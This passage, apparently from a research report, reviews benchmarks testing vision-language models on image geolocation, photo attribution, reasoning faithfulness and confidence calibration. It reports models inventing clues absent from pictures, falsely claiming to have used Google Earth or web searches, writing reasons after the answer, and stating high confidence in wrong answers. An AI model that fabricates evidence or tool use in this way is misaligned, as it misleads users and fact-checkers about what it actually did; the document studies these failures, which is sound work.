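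Its successor *M4FC* (2025) scores models on the source, date and location of images, among other details. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the best scores for location (45.0%) and date (30.3%). These scores include partial credit, so they are not percentages of correct answers. Location scored higher than date, as it did in the Tow Center's results.

*M4FC* scores answers about an image's source with METEOR, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference text. This method is better suited to summaries than to credits. If the correct answer is "photograph by Alberto Saiz for the Associated Press", an answer that replaces his name with John Smith's still shares six of its eight words. A model could therefore score high while naming the wrong person, and a low score could mean either that it invented a photographer or that it left the name out.

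Another approach is to search for an image's source instead of asking a model to recall it. *NewsRECON* (2026), for example, retrieves news articles to supply an image's context. This is closer to what a fact-checker does, because a reader can compare the retrieved article with the picture.

Museum objects offer a cleaner test of attribution because curators have already recorded who made them. *Pothen* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on images of 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. The models had to give each object's title, culture, period, place of origin and creator. The worst model got all five right for 2.1% of the objects, and the best for 7.9%.

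When a model named the right creator, it got at least one other detail wrong in 83.5% of cases. A correct name is therefore weak evidence that the model has identified the object. In the error analysis, the models' attributions followed the style an object resembled rather than the record of its making. The team also tested two models without images, and adding the image raised their scores for culture, period and origin by 12.6 to 32.2 points. The models did use the images, but this was not enough for them to give a consistent account of a single object.

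Photographers have recognisable styles too. *Seeing Behind the Camera* (2015) introduced the task of identifying who took a photograph, with 181,948 images by renowned photographers. The study long predates today's vision-language models and used classifiers trained for the task. Classifiers that used features describing the objects and scenes in a picture did better than those that used low-level visual features, and better than human judges.

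This shows that a picture can contain evidence about its photographer when the candidates are well known and the system has learned from their other work. Press photographs rarely meet those conditions. The person who took one may be an agency photographer with little recognisable style, or a bystander who has published nothing else. A classifier with a fixed list of names cannot identify that bystander and would credit the picture to someone on its list.

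## Expert checks of the reasons models give

Judging a model's reasons as well as its answer requires someone who knows which clues in a picture point to the place. For *GeoRC*, Talreja and colleagues relied on three GeoGuessr players who are also co-authors of the paper: Radu Casapu, the 2025 champion, and Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam, who rank in the game's top 0.01%.

The players wrote 800 chains of reasons for 500 Street View scenes. All three covered the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves. They were instructed to describe a feature and say where it occurs, so that a non-expert could check the claim. For a roadside post, for example, they were to describe its reflector and black cap and say that such posts occur in Austria and the former Yugoslav countries, rather than just call it Austrian. They cited infrastructure such as poles and posts most often, followed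 by vegetation and architecture.

### How GeoRC scores a chain of reasons

A small language model, Qwen3-4B, compares the tested model's chain with an expert's chain for the same scene. It takes each point in the model's chain and rates from 0 to 100 how closely it matches anything the expert wrote. The average of these ratings is the precision. The judge then works in the other direction, from each of the expert's points to the model's chain, and that average is the recall. The two combine into an F1 score, which is low if either of them is low:

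F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model gives four clues, and the judge rates them 80, 60, 0 and 0. Precision is the average, 35. If the expert gave five clues, rated 80, 60, 0, 0 and 0, recall is 28 and the F1 score is about 31. The judge gives no credit for naming the same country or for a clue of a different kind, so a true remark about the trees scores zero if the expert wrote only about the road.

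Talreja and colleagues gave a text model the true country and city, but not the picture, and asked it for reasons, to find out how well a chain could score without visual evidence. Its chains averaged 18.1. A model told that a scene is in Norway can guess that there are snow poles and wooden houses, and some of these guesses will match. The table compares this baseline with the models in the January 2026 benchmark.

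| Source of the reasons | Average F1 | Correct country |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's chain for a different scene | 1.9 | – |
| Text model given the location but no picture | 18.1 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.2 | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.1 | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8 | 88.0% |
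| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Experts, compared with each other | 56.7 | 90.0–97.3% |

The four small open models scored only 4 to 11 points above the baseline, and Talreja and colleagues conclude that these models extract very little from the image. But the baseline had an advantage because it was given the location. The open models named the wrong country for 31 to 42% of the scenes, and reasons for a wrong country are less likely to match an expert's. They must also have used the image to some extent, since they could hardly have named the right country so often without it. The baseline is more useful as a measure of how much of a plausible explanation can come from the place name alone. It scored about a third as high as two experts do when compared with each other.

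The large closed models were nearly as good as the experts at naming the country. Gemini 3 Pro was right for 90.4% of the scenes, Casapu for 97.3% and the least accurate expert for 90.0%. The models' reasons were much further behind the experts'. Among these models, better reasons did not mean more accurate answers. GPT-4.1 had the highest F1 score but the lowest country accuracy by ten percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest F1 score and the second-highest accuracy.

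The judge compares two texts without the picture, so a clue that the model made up scores zero, but a real clue that the expert left out may also score zero. A low F1 score therefore doesn't measure how many clues a model invented. Experts leave out many clues because a few good ones are enough to identify a country. They score only 56.7 when compared with each other, so 57 is a more realistic target for a model than 100. The experts also sometimes used the game's compass, which the models did not have.

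The 13-point gap between the experts and GPT-4.1 therefore has several possible causes. The closed models' precision was between 46 and 52, and their recall was between 38 and 48. The experts' precision and recall average about 60, and it makes sense to average them because swapping the experts in a pair turns one into the other. Most of the closed models fell further short on recall, which suggests that missing the experts' clues lowered their scores more than adding clues of their own.

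The judge is only moderately reliable. On 225 pairs of chains that the experts also graded, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.69, so they explain just under half of the variation in the experts' scores. It was typically off by about 12 points, nearly as much as the gap between the experts and the best model. One chain's score therefore means little, but the averages are more reliable because they cover hundreds of chains and random errors largely cancel out. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's average is 42.3 to 45.1, well below the experts' 55.1 to 58.3.

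A vision-language judge that was given the picture agreed less well with the experts, at 0.50, than a judge without it. It may miss the same small details as the models it grades.

Yang and Deng (2026), in *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*, report that a system built on Qwen3.5-122B reached an F1 score of 60.3 on GeoRC, above the experts. It retrieves short rules that GPT-5.2 extracted from champions' reasoning. However, the same comparison gives 48.9 to GeoCLIP, which outputs coordinates and no reasons at all. That is higher than any closed model in the original benchmark, so the two sets of scores can't be on the same scale. The system also scored 56.9 without any of its rules and 57.6 with randomly chosen ones, so the rules added only about three points. (An evidence checklist adapted from GeoRC, which Zhang and Wang added to one of their prompts, belongs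 with the experiments on cautionary prompts.)

### What is wrong with the reasons

Talreja and colleagues also read the low-scoring chains and sorted their errors into types. One type is tying a clue to a single country when it occurs in several. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the white post beside the Czech road "the most definitive piece of evidence" and identified it as the standard German design. The post was real and the model described it well enough, but it did not rule out the Czech Republic. In another scene, GPT-5 took banana plants, cassava, simple overhead wiring and a small satellite dish as signs of the Philippines. The place was in Indonesia, where all of these are also common.

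The F1 score may not reflect this kind of error. Under the experts' grading rules, "white outer lines typical of Africa" and the same lines "typical of the Middle East" count as agreement, because graders judge only the feature. If an expert had mentioned the Czech post, Gemini could have received full credit for citing it while drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

Other clues are not in the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a factory on the horizon of a farming scene in India and identified it as a particular sugar company's plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt. It also described the image as a specific Street View panorama on a farm road west of the Nile. A reader would have to compare the buildings to catch the error, as with the kitchen that o4-mini-high placed in Kharkiv.

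Models also claim to have used tools they did not have, as Copilot did in its invented report on the Myanmar photograph. Qwen3-VL wrote that it had examined Google Earth and found that an Australian scene lay in New Zealand's Canterbury region, around Featherston, in the Wairarapa area of the North Island. Canterbury is on the South Island, as a look at the map would have shown.

False claims of having searched the web may be very common. According to the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), about 75% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning traces on geolocation questions mention a web search. The evaluators believe that all of these searches were invented, because the model often gave wrong answers even for pictures that came from the web. But a real search can also fail, so this argument is weaker than the one in GeoRC, where the models had no tools. The 75% is approximate because a language model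 helped with the count.

The last type is a true statement that does not help choose between candidate answers. For the same Australian scene, Llama 3.2 identified the right country and described the blue sky with white clouds as consistent with the climate of Victoria, but the sky would have been just as consistent with New Zealand or Norway. The crowds and smoke that Grok cited for the school video have the same problem. A list of such statements can look like a thorough argument without containing any evidence.

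Experts often rely on details that take up very few pixels. They recognised a scene in Panama by the yellow and black stripes on the ends of a bridge, and one in Norway by distant snow poles and barely visible dashes along the road. Even the best models did not mention these details. This may be because the image encoder discards fine detail, but the two examples Talreja and colleagues use to test this give mixed evidence. They reduced two pictures from 2880 × 1546 pixels to 256 × 256 and gave both versions of each to Gemma 3. Its guesses changed from North Dakota to Kharkiv and from Vermont to the Cotswolds. A person could still make out the power lines and road signs in the small versions. Gemma still mentioned power lines in one of them, but now as evidence that the picture was taken in Ukraine.

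### Reasons written after the answer

Gemma cited the same power lines in support of two different locations. With the large picture, it described them as common in rural North America. With the small one, it called them a "significant clue" in its explanation for Kharkiv. This is what one would expect if the model picks a place first and then finds clues to support it.

James Hays, one of the researchers behind GeoRC, asked Georgia Tech why an invented property is "so often consistent with the correct guess". He thinks a model generally recognises a scene as, say, Italian for many reasons at once and then looks for supporting evidence, some of it real and some made up.

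His question contains a good argument. An invented clue carries no information from the picture, so a model that worked out its answer from one would usually be wrong. When the answer is right and the invented clue fits it, the model must have got the location from something else. The simplest explanation for the fit is that the model based the clue on the answer.

However, an invented clue could fit the correct country and still have helped to produce the answer. A general impression that a street is Ukrainian could lead a model to read a blurred sign as Cyrillic, and that reading could then lead it to a particular town. Hays also gives no figure for how often invented clues agree with correct guesses, and people who audit these chains may be more likely to notice the cases that fit than those that don't.

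The order of the text doesn't show whether the reasons led to the answer. A model that names the place first may have considered the clues in hidden steps before writing, and a champion may recognise Norway at a glance and work out the reasons afterwards. The instructions asked the experts to record their actual thought process, but people don't have full access to that either. Their reasons are still useful to a reader because the poles and road markings are in the picture and narrow down the place.

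Whether a model used its stated clues to reach its answer matters most when somebody checks one of them. If the model relied on the clue, finding that it is false should make the reader doubt the answer. If the model added the clue afterwards, a false one is much weaker evidence against the location, and a true one adds little support.

### EarthWhere's reasoning scores

If the reasons a model gives produce its answers, models that use better clues should also give better answers. This can be tested with EarthWhere, the benchmark Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Where on Earth?*. It includes 310 images taken from YouTube and Bilibili (a Chinese video site) videos in which people work out a location step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed the videos and proposed clues, and 861 clues remained after seven doctoral students checked them.

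The reasoning score adds up the weights of the clues that a model used. The weights are Shapley values, which divide credit according to how much each clue adds to every possible combination of the others. Suppose a street sign alone would give an answer of quality 0.6, a hill alone 0.2, and the two together 1.0. The sign adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its weight is the average, 0.7. The hill's weight is 0.3. A model that used only the sign would score 0.7. In practice, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimates the answer qualities.

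The table shows the results for questions that ask for a place name. The answer score is the share of levels, from country down to street, that the model got right before its first error.

| Model | YouTube: answer | YouTube: reasoning | Bilibili: answer | Bilibili: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no web search | 79.6% | 0.76 | 26.1% | 0.52 |
| o3, with web search | 90.1% | 0.68 | 22.0% | 0.55 |
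| GPT-5, with web search | 75.6% | 0.32 | 28.1% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o, no web search | 71.9% | 0.69 | 23.2% | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4, no web search | 50.8% | 0.52 | 10.6% | 0.22 |

GPT-5 had the best answers on the Bilibili pictures but one of the lower reasoning scores. Qian and colleagues explain that GPT-5 shows only a summary of its reasoning, so it may have used clues that never appeared in the text. With more reasoning effort, its reasoning score on the YouTube pictures rose from 0.18 to 0.32, while its answers got worse, from 81.9% to 75.6%. GPT-5's reasoning score therefore probably depends heavily on how much of its reasoning it displays.

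Across individual questions, the correlation between a model's reasoning score and its answer score ranged from 0.12 for GPT-5 with web search to 0.39 for GPT-4o. Even at 0.39, the reasoning score accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the answer score. Correlations this weak would be expected if Hays is right, but there are more ordinary explanations. Qian and colleagues found that models frequently used several clues correctly but missed the decisive one. The clues also come from one person's solution to each picture, and a model could work out the location another way. Another problem is that Gemini 2.5 Pro helped propose and weight the clues and also had some of the highest reasoning scores.

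In another experiment in the benchmark, Qian and colleagues added one, two or three of the verified clues to the question, and the answers generally improved. This suggests that a model can reason from a clue to a place when it is given the clue. The experiment doesn't show whether a model does so with the clues it lists itself.

### Removing or changing the cited clue

A more direct test is to edit the clue out of the picture and ask again. If the answer changes, the clue mattered. If the answer stays the same, the clue was not necessary, but it may still have contributed, because the other clues could be enough without it. Changing the clue to point to a different place is more informative, because it then conflicts with the remaining clues.

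To help protect people's privacy, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, had OpenAI's o3 (April 2025 version) list the clues that could give away the location of 172 photographs of the kind people post on social media. They then used an image editor to alter one clue in each photograph and had o3 estimate where the edited version was taken.

| Edit | Country correct | City correct | Street correct |
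|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 28.6% | 13.4% |
| Clue removed | 95.6% | 22.1% | 11.9% |
| Clue replaced | 75.9% | 15.4% | 9.3% |
| False clue added | 71.4% | 13.2% | 4.9% |

Removing the clue changed o3's answer from the correct country to a wrong one in only about four of the 172 photographs. In one example, o3 identified a shopping street as being in Columbus, Ohio, mainly because of a Tiffany & Co. shopfront. After the shopfront was removed, it gave the same answer but cited other features. We would expect this if Hays's account were right, but also if o3 had several good clues and needed only some of them. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), which also tested o3 on masked clues, favours the second explanation and warns that hiding one clue may not be enough when others remain.

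The tests with false clues suggest that the clues models cite can influence their answers. When the editor added a plaque naming a José Martí plaza to the Columbus scene, o3 changed its answer to Coral Gables, Florida, and changed its explanation to match. In that case, the stated reason matched what had changed the answer. The small edits by Shi and colleagues and the false place names that Li and colleagues put on signs also show that local details can change a model's answer.

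The removal result is also weaker than it looks, because the clue that Xu and colleagues edited was not necessarily the one o3 considered most important. They ranked the clues by this score:

0.8 · (1 − share of the picture covered) + 0.2 · relevance

A clue that covers 2% of the picture and has a relevance of 0.3 scores 0.84, while one that covers 20% and has a relevance of 0.9 scores 0.82, so the editor would remove the less relevant clue. The false clues also had an advantage, because o3 wrote the instructions for the edits meant to mislead it. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's country accuracy also fell, from 98.9% to 65.7%, when Xu and colleagues used o3 to choose the most misleading of the three edits for each picture.

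A clearer test would use two copies of each image, one without any of the clues the model cites and the other without an equal amount of uncited detail. If the answer changed only when the uncited detail was removed, the stated reasons could hardly have produced it. *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (2026) applies a related method to image classifiers, measuring the influence of clues instead of asking the model for its reasons. It finds the parts of a picture that most influence a classifier's choice among three countries, and checks them by deleting and inserting regions. Crops of these parts predicted the country better than random crops of similar size.

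Models can also gather new evidence by looking around. *GeoAgent* reports that models struggled to give up a wrong first guess even when later views contradicted it, and calls this confirmation bias. But part of the pattern follows from sorting the rounds by whether they end in the correct city. Rounds that do must have moved towards it, and the others may have offered less helpful views.

Experiments outside geolocation have compared how often models mention a clue with how much it affects their answers. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight open models on about 5,300 pairs of pictures that differ by one object, such as a backpack. For each pair, the researchers measured how far removing the object shifted the model's probabilities for the possible answers, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the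 object. If explanations reflect what affects the answer, they should mention the object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

The explanations tracked the influential objects only weakly, but every model did better on both datasets when it answered first and explained afterwards. The average correlation was 0.30 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other when the models answered first, compared with 0.20 and 0.13 when they explained first. Giving reasons after the answer is therefore not in itself a sign that the reasons are false.

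Some of this difference may be noise. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers also ran 500 pictures through the editor without removing anything. When the model explained first, this shifted its probabilities by 0.079 on average, compared with 0.138 when an object was removed. When it answered first, the average shifts were 0.035 and 0.096. More than half of the shift when the model explained first could therefore be unrelated to the missing object, and random shifts of that size would lower the correlation.

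*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found a related weakness in models that bring visual evidence into their reasoning steps, which is that they largely ignored that evidence. Neither study used photographs of unknown places, which offer a model far more clues than a single backpack. But both give reason to doubt that a clue affected an answer just because the model mentioned it.

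## Measurements of stated confidence against correctness

Most readers can't judge a model's reasons the way a GeoGuessr champion can, so they may rely on its stated confidence. Hedged wording was a poor guide to correctness in the Tow Center's small test. Larger studies collect confidence as a number and compare it with the share of answers that are correct.

### Calibration error and ranking

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

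ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are correct and conf is their average stated confidence. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are correct, the gap is 30 points and the ECE is 0.30. If it then gives ten more at 60% and eight are correct, the gap in that bin is 20 points in the other direction, and the ECE for all twenty is 0.25. The model's average confidence (75%) is close to its accuracy (70%), but the ECE is large because an underconfident bin doesn't cancel an overconfident one.

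A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well stated confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always states 60% has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

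A model can also be badly calibrated and still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it attaches 99% to six correct answers and 95% to four wrong ones, its AUROC is a perfect 1 and its ECE is 0.37. The stated confidences are far too high to take literally, but a user who had seen enough of them could learn to discard any answer below 97%.

### Checking a claimed place

GeoVerify, the second task in GeoContext, measures confidence on a question similar to one a fact-checker would ask. Zhang and Wang show a model a street photograph and the name of a place, and ask whether the photograph was taken within 150 metres of it, which is about the distance at which delivery and ride-hailing platforms treat an arrival as complete. The prompt requires a yes or no answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, with any uncertainty expressed in the number rather than the verdict. Because both locations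 are known, the scoring avoids the errors in converting names to coordinates that affected GeoHint.

The false claims name places in five distance bands, from 150–300 metres to 3–6 km away. Where possible, Zhang and Wang chose false places that people use about as often as the true one to describe their own location. This makes it harder for a model to reject a claim just because it names a famous museum and the photograph shows an ordinary street. The test used 100 photographs from 90 of the GeoContext sites and the same five models as GeoHint.

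The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that a model accepts. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of false claims that it accepts. A model that always answers "yes" has a perfect hit rate, and one that always answers "no" has no false acceptances, so neither rate alone measures skill. Zhang and Wang combine them into d′, a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A model that accepts 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones has a d′ of 1, as does a model that accepts 50% of true claims and 16% of false ones. The second model answers "yes" much less often but distinguishes true claims from false ones equally well. At a d′ of 0, a model accepts true and false claims equally often. Zhang and Wang use 1 as the threshold for usable discrimination.

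| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ at 150–300 m | d′ at 3–6 km | False acceptances at 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 0.68 | 2.36 | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 0.32 | 1.95 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 0.51 | 1.13 | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 0.24 | 1.07 | 99.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 0.22 | 0.82 | 65.0% |
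| All models | 69.9% | 37.7% | 0.33 | 1.20 | 83.8% |

No model reached a d′ of 1 for places just outside the limit. The false acceptance rates in the table cover all distances, so they understate how often models accept a place one street away. Zhang and Wang also report each model's bias towards "yes" or "no" by distance, so the rates at each distance can be calculated. In the nearest band, Gemini accepted about 79% of false claims and 93.5% of true ones. Claude Opus 5 accepted about 35% of false claims and 47% of true ones.

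With rates this close, a "yes" is weak evidence that the claim is true. If a photograph is equally likely to show the claimed place or one 200 metres away, a "yes" from Gemini raises the chance that the claim is true from 50% to about 54%. If the alternative is drawn from all five bands in the same proportions as in the test, a "yes" raises the chance from 50% to about 73%. Gemini stated a confidence of 0.95 or more in half of its false acceptances.

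A platform or newsroom that accepted a "yes" only at a confidence of 0.8 or more would still pass about 32% of false claims. Pooled over the models, 37.7% of false claims got a "yes", and 83.8% of those answers had a confidence of at least 0.8 (0.377 × 0.838 ≈ 0.32). For the larger Qwen model, this threshold would pass about 44% of false claims and remove almost none of the mistaken "yes" answers.

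For Claude Opus 5 the same calculation gives only about 1.3% (0.131 × 0.098). But this model also rejected more than half of the true claims, and Zhang and Wang don't report how many of its correct acceptances reached 0.8, so the filter might discard many of those as well. A newsroom using this model with the filter would let few false locations through but would also get little help confirming true ones.

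The 1.3% also depends on very few answers. Zhang and Wang ran Opus at a third of the rate of the other models because each call cost much more. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 177 false claims, or 18.8% of those it judged, so it judged about 940. If Opus judged a third as many, it wrongly accepted about 41, only about four of them with a stated confidence of 0.8 or above. A few different answers could have doubled or halved the figure. But the gap between Opus and the two Qwen models is too large for that to explain.

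Two control tests suggest that the models were using the photographs. When Zhang and Wang replaced each photograph with one from another continent, the false acceptance rate fell from 37.7% to 5.0%, and with a plain grey image it fell to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception, still accepting 18.1% of the claims with a photograph from another continent. Before running the test, Zhang and Wang had decided to call the task invalid if the overall rate exceeded 20%.

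The study had also set a rule that the overall result would count as informative only if the pooled d′ was below 0.5 in the nearest band and above 1.5 in the farthest. The values were 0.33 and 1.20, so the pooled result is inconclusive by that rule. Only Claude Opus 5 met both conditions, which limits what one can conclude about how discrimination improves with distance across models in general. The finding that most false acceptances come with high confidence doesn't depend on the rule.

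### Confidence when the model has to supply the name

A location can be given at several levels, such as country, town or building, and a single confidence figure may be accurate for one level but not another. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,455 photographs, taken in 80 countries, that contained few landmarks or readable signs. The strongest models named the right country for 77.6% of the photographs, with a median error of 893 km. A confidence of 78% could therefore be about right for the country and far too high for any town. GeoHint's prompt addresses this by asking for separate confidence figures for the neighbourhood and the building.

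Large tests of whether models can name what a picture shows usually cover more than places. *WorldVQA: Measuring Atomic World Knowledge in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tests whether a model can do this from memory, without having to reason its way to the answer. Geography is one of its eight categories, which also include nature, culture and brands.

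The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* reports that Gemini 3 Pro stated a confidence of 95% or more in over 85% of cases, whether or not the answer was correct. Its accuracy was below 50%. Even if all its correct answers were given with that confidence, at most 59% of the confident answers were correct (50 out of 85), at least 36 points below the stated confidence.

The best-calibrated model was Kimi K2.5, with a calibration error of 37.9%. Moonshot AI made both the model and the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking, but an error of 38 points is still large. These figures cover all eight categories, and confidence in naming a bird or a logo may differ from confidence in naming a street. Even so, these tasks are closer to recalling a landmark or a much-published photograph than the maths questions that dominate other calibration studies.

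### Does a picture make confidence less reliable?

The questions in *TimeSpot* and *WorldVQA* are hard, so a model could score badly because of the subject rather than the image. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes by using problems that exist both as pictures and as text, such as a function shown as a graph or written as a formula. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.353 with pictures and 0.008 with text. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.111 and 0.007.

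The low errors with text don't show that the models assess themselves well in that format. Text made these problems easy, and a model that is nearly always right can be nearly always certain without being overconfident. But the models' confidence stayed high when the picture made the same problem harder. The same could happen in geolocation if a model that is usually right about clear street scenes is just as confident about blurred ones.

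Xuan and colleagues also compared types of models. The table shows some of their results. It gives accuracy only for the factual questions about images, which are the closest to questions about provenance.

| Model | Accuracy, factual questions | ECE, factual questions | ECE, university-level questions | ECE, visual maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.6% | 0.085 | 0.047 | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 66.5% | 0.069 | 0.174 | 0.327 |
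| o1 | 70.6% | 0.145 | 0.245 | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.1% | 0.275 | 0.321 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.6% | 0.371 | 0.392 | 0.580 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were almost equally accurate on the factual questions, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was four times as large, so accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration. Xuan and colleagues attribute the better calibration of o3 and o4-mini to the way these models work with images while reasoning, whereas o1 reasons mainly in text. That may be right, but OpenAI doesn't publish how it trained the models, so another difference in training could equally be responsible.

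The table also shows that good calibration in one subject doesn't carry over to another. o4-mini was off by 7 points on factual questions and 33 on visual maths. A company's claim that its model is well calibrated therefore reveals little about locations unless the test included them. (Size may matter too. *See the World, Discover Knowledge* (2025) found GPT-4o better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini on factual questions in Chinese.)

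Xuan and colleagues propose a two-step prompt to improve calibration without retraining. The model first describes the picture and states how confident it is in the description. It then answers the question, taking that confidence into account. They tried the prompt on two Qwen2.5-VL models and compared it with self-reflection, in which the model answers and rates its answer in a second step.

| Prompt for Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Accuracy | ECE |
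|---|---|---|
| Reason, answer and state confidence in one step | 53.7% | 0.431 |
| Self-reflection | 52.3% | 0.402 |
| Describe and rate the picture first | 57.0% | 0.365 |

The new prompt has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but it didn't lower the model's stated confidence any more than self-reflection did. If a model is overconfident in every confidence bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives its average confidence. On that assumption, average confidence is about 97% for the one-step prompt, 93% for self-reflection and 94% for the new prompt. The new prompt's advantage over self-reflection therefore comes from getting more answers right. With either of these two prompts, the model would still state more than 90% confidence on average, while little more than half of its answers are correct.

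### Training separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

Training might lower stated confidence even if prompts barely do. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) starts from the observation that a single confidence number mixes two kinds of error, misreading the image and reasoning wrongly from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the second kind of error about the Czech road when it described the post correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A reader who knew that the model was sure about the post but unsure what it implied would know to check the conclusion.

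Their method trains a model to write a description of the picture and a chain of reasoning, and to give a confidence for each. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one:

overall = 2 · seeing · reasoning / (seeing + reasoning)

With 0.9 for the post and 0.3 for the inference, the overall confidence is 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6.

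The training rewards correct answers and subtracts a penalty equal to the squared difference between the overall confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.9 brings a penalty of 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, or 0.33 on average. A confidence of 0.6 brings an average penalty of 0.24, the lowest possible. Under the accuracy scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise, the model loses nothing by overstating its confidence.

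This works for the overall answer, because the training questions have known solutions. The descriptions have no such answer key, so Xiao and colleagues estimate how far the model can trust what it sees. They hide 80% of the picture at random and measure how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. If they hardly change, the model was probably writing from its prior and not from the picture. A second measure, the entropy of those probabilities, is low when the model strongly favours one word at each step. The estimate is high when the picture matters a lot and the entropy is low:

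visual certainty = log(change when the picture is hidden) − log(entropy)

(Each term also includes a tiny constant to avoid the logarithm of zero.) Training then moves the model's stated visual confidence towards a rescaled version of this estimate.

The training set had 12,000 questions, and the thirteen test benchmarks mostly covered maths and other visual reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098 and the AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763. Accuracy also rose, from 51.6% to 72.7%, so as much as two thirds of the fall in ECE could be due to better answers. RLCR, an earlier method, is a fairer comparison because it also trains the model for accuracy but uses a single confidence score. It reached nearly the same accuracy (70.4%) with a higher ECE of 0.167.

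Splitting RLCR's confidence in two barely changed its expected calibration error (ECE), which was 0.164. The error fell only when the training also included the estimate of visual certainty. This suggests that asking a chatbot for two numbers, one for the clues and one for the place, would help little without that training.

One test directly relevant to fabrication compared average stated confidence on a set of maths questions with and without the pictures needed to answer them.

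| Model | With the picture | Without the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

The untrained model stated an average confidence of about 70% in answers about pictures it had never received. VL-Calibration's average of 22% is still too high for questions nobody can answer, but it is low enough for a confidence threshold to catch most such answers if individual scores don't vary too widely around it. ChatGPT may also have answered about the Glasgow fire without receiving the picture, if the link didn't open.

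### Does the confidence depend on the reasoning?

A model could achieve all of this without assessing its own reasoning. It might learn that it gets a certain kind of question right 80% of the time, and attach 0.8 to each of them. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested for this in Qwen3-VL-4B and the VL-Calibration model built on it. They confirmed through their own measurements that the training greatly improves the ECE and the AUROC, so the dispute is about how the model arrives at its confidence scores.

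In the first test, the researchers kept the question and picture the same and replaced one part of the model's text with a substantially different version. They compared the probabilities the model gave to each confidence score from 0 to 10 before and after the replacement, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They counted a divergence of 0.1 or less as little change. The table gives the share of cases with little change on four sets of maths questions.

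| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The confidence changed more often than not when the reasoning changed, although Yang and colleagues call the influence limited. It changed much less when the answer changed. In geolocation, a model that behaved this way would give about the same confidence to Peshawar as to Kabul for the same video.

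Training appears to have made the confidence less responsive in all three rows, but the two columns don't measure quite the same thing. Qwen3-VL gives a single confidence, while VL-Calibration gives one for visual perception and one for reasoning, and Yang and colleagues average the changes in the two. If a new description shifts the visual confidence by 0.18 and leaves the reasoning confidence alone, as the design intends, the average is 0.09 and the case counts as little change. Some of the increase in cases with little change may therefore come from the averaging.

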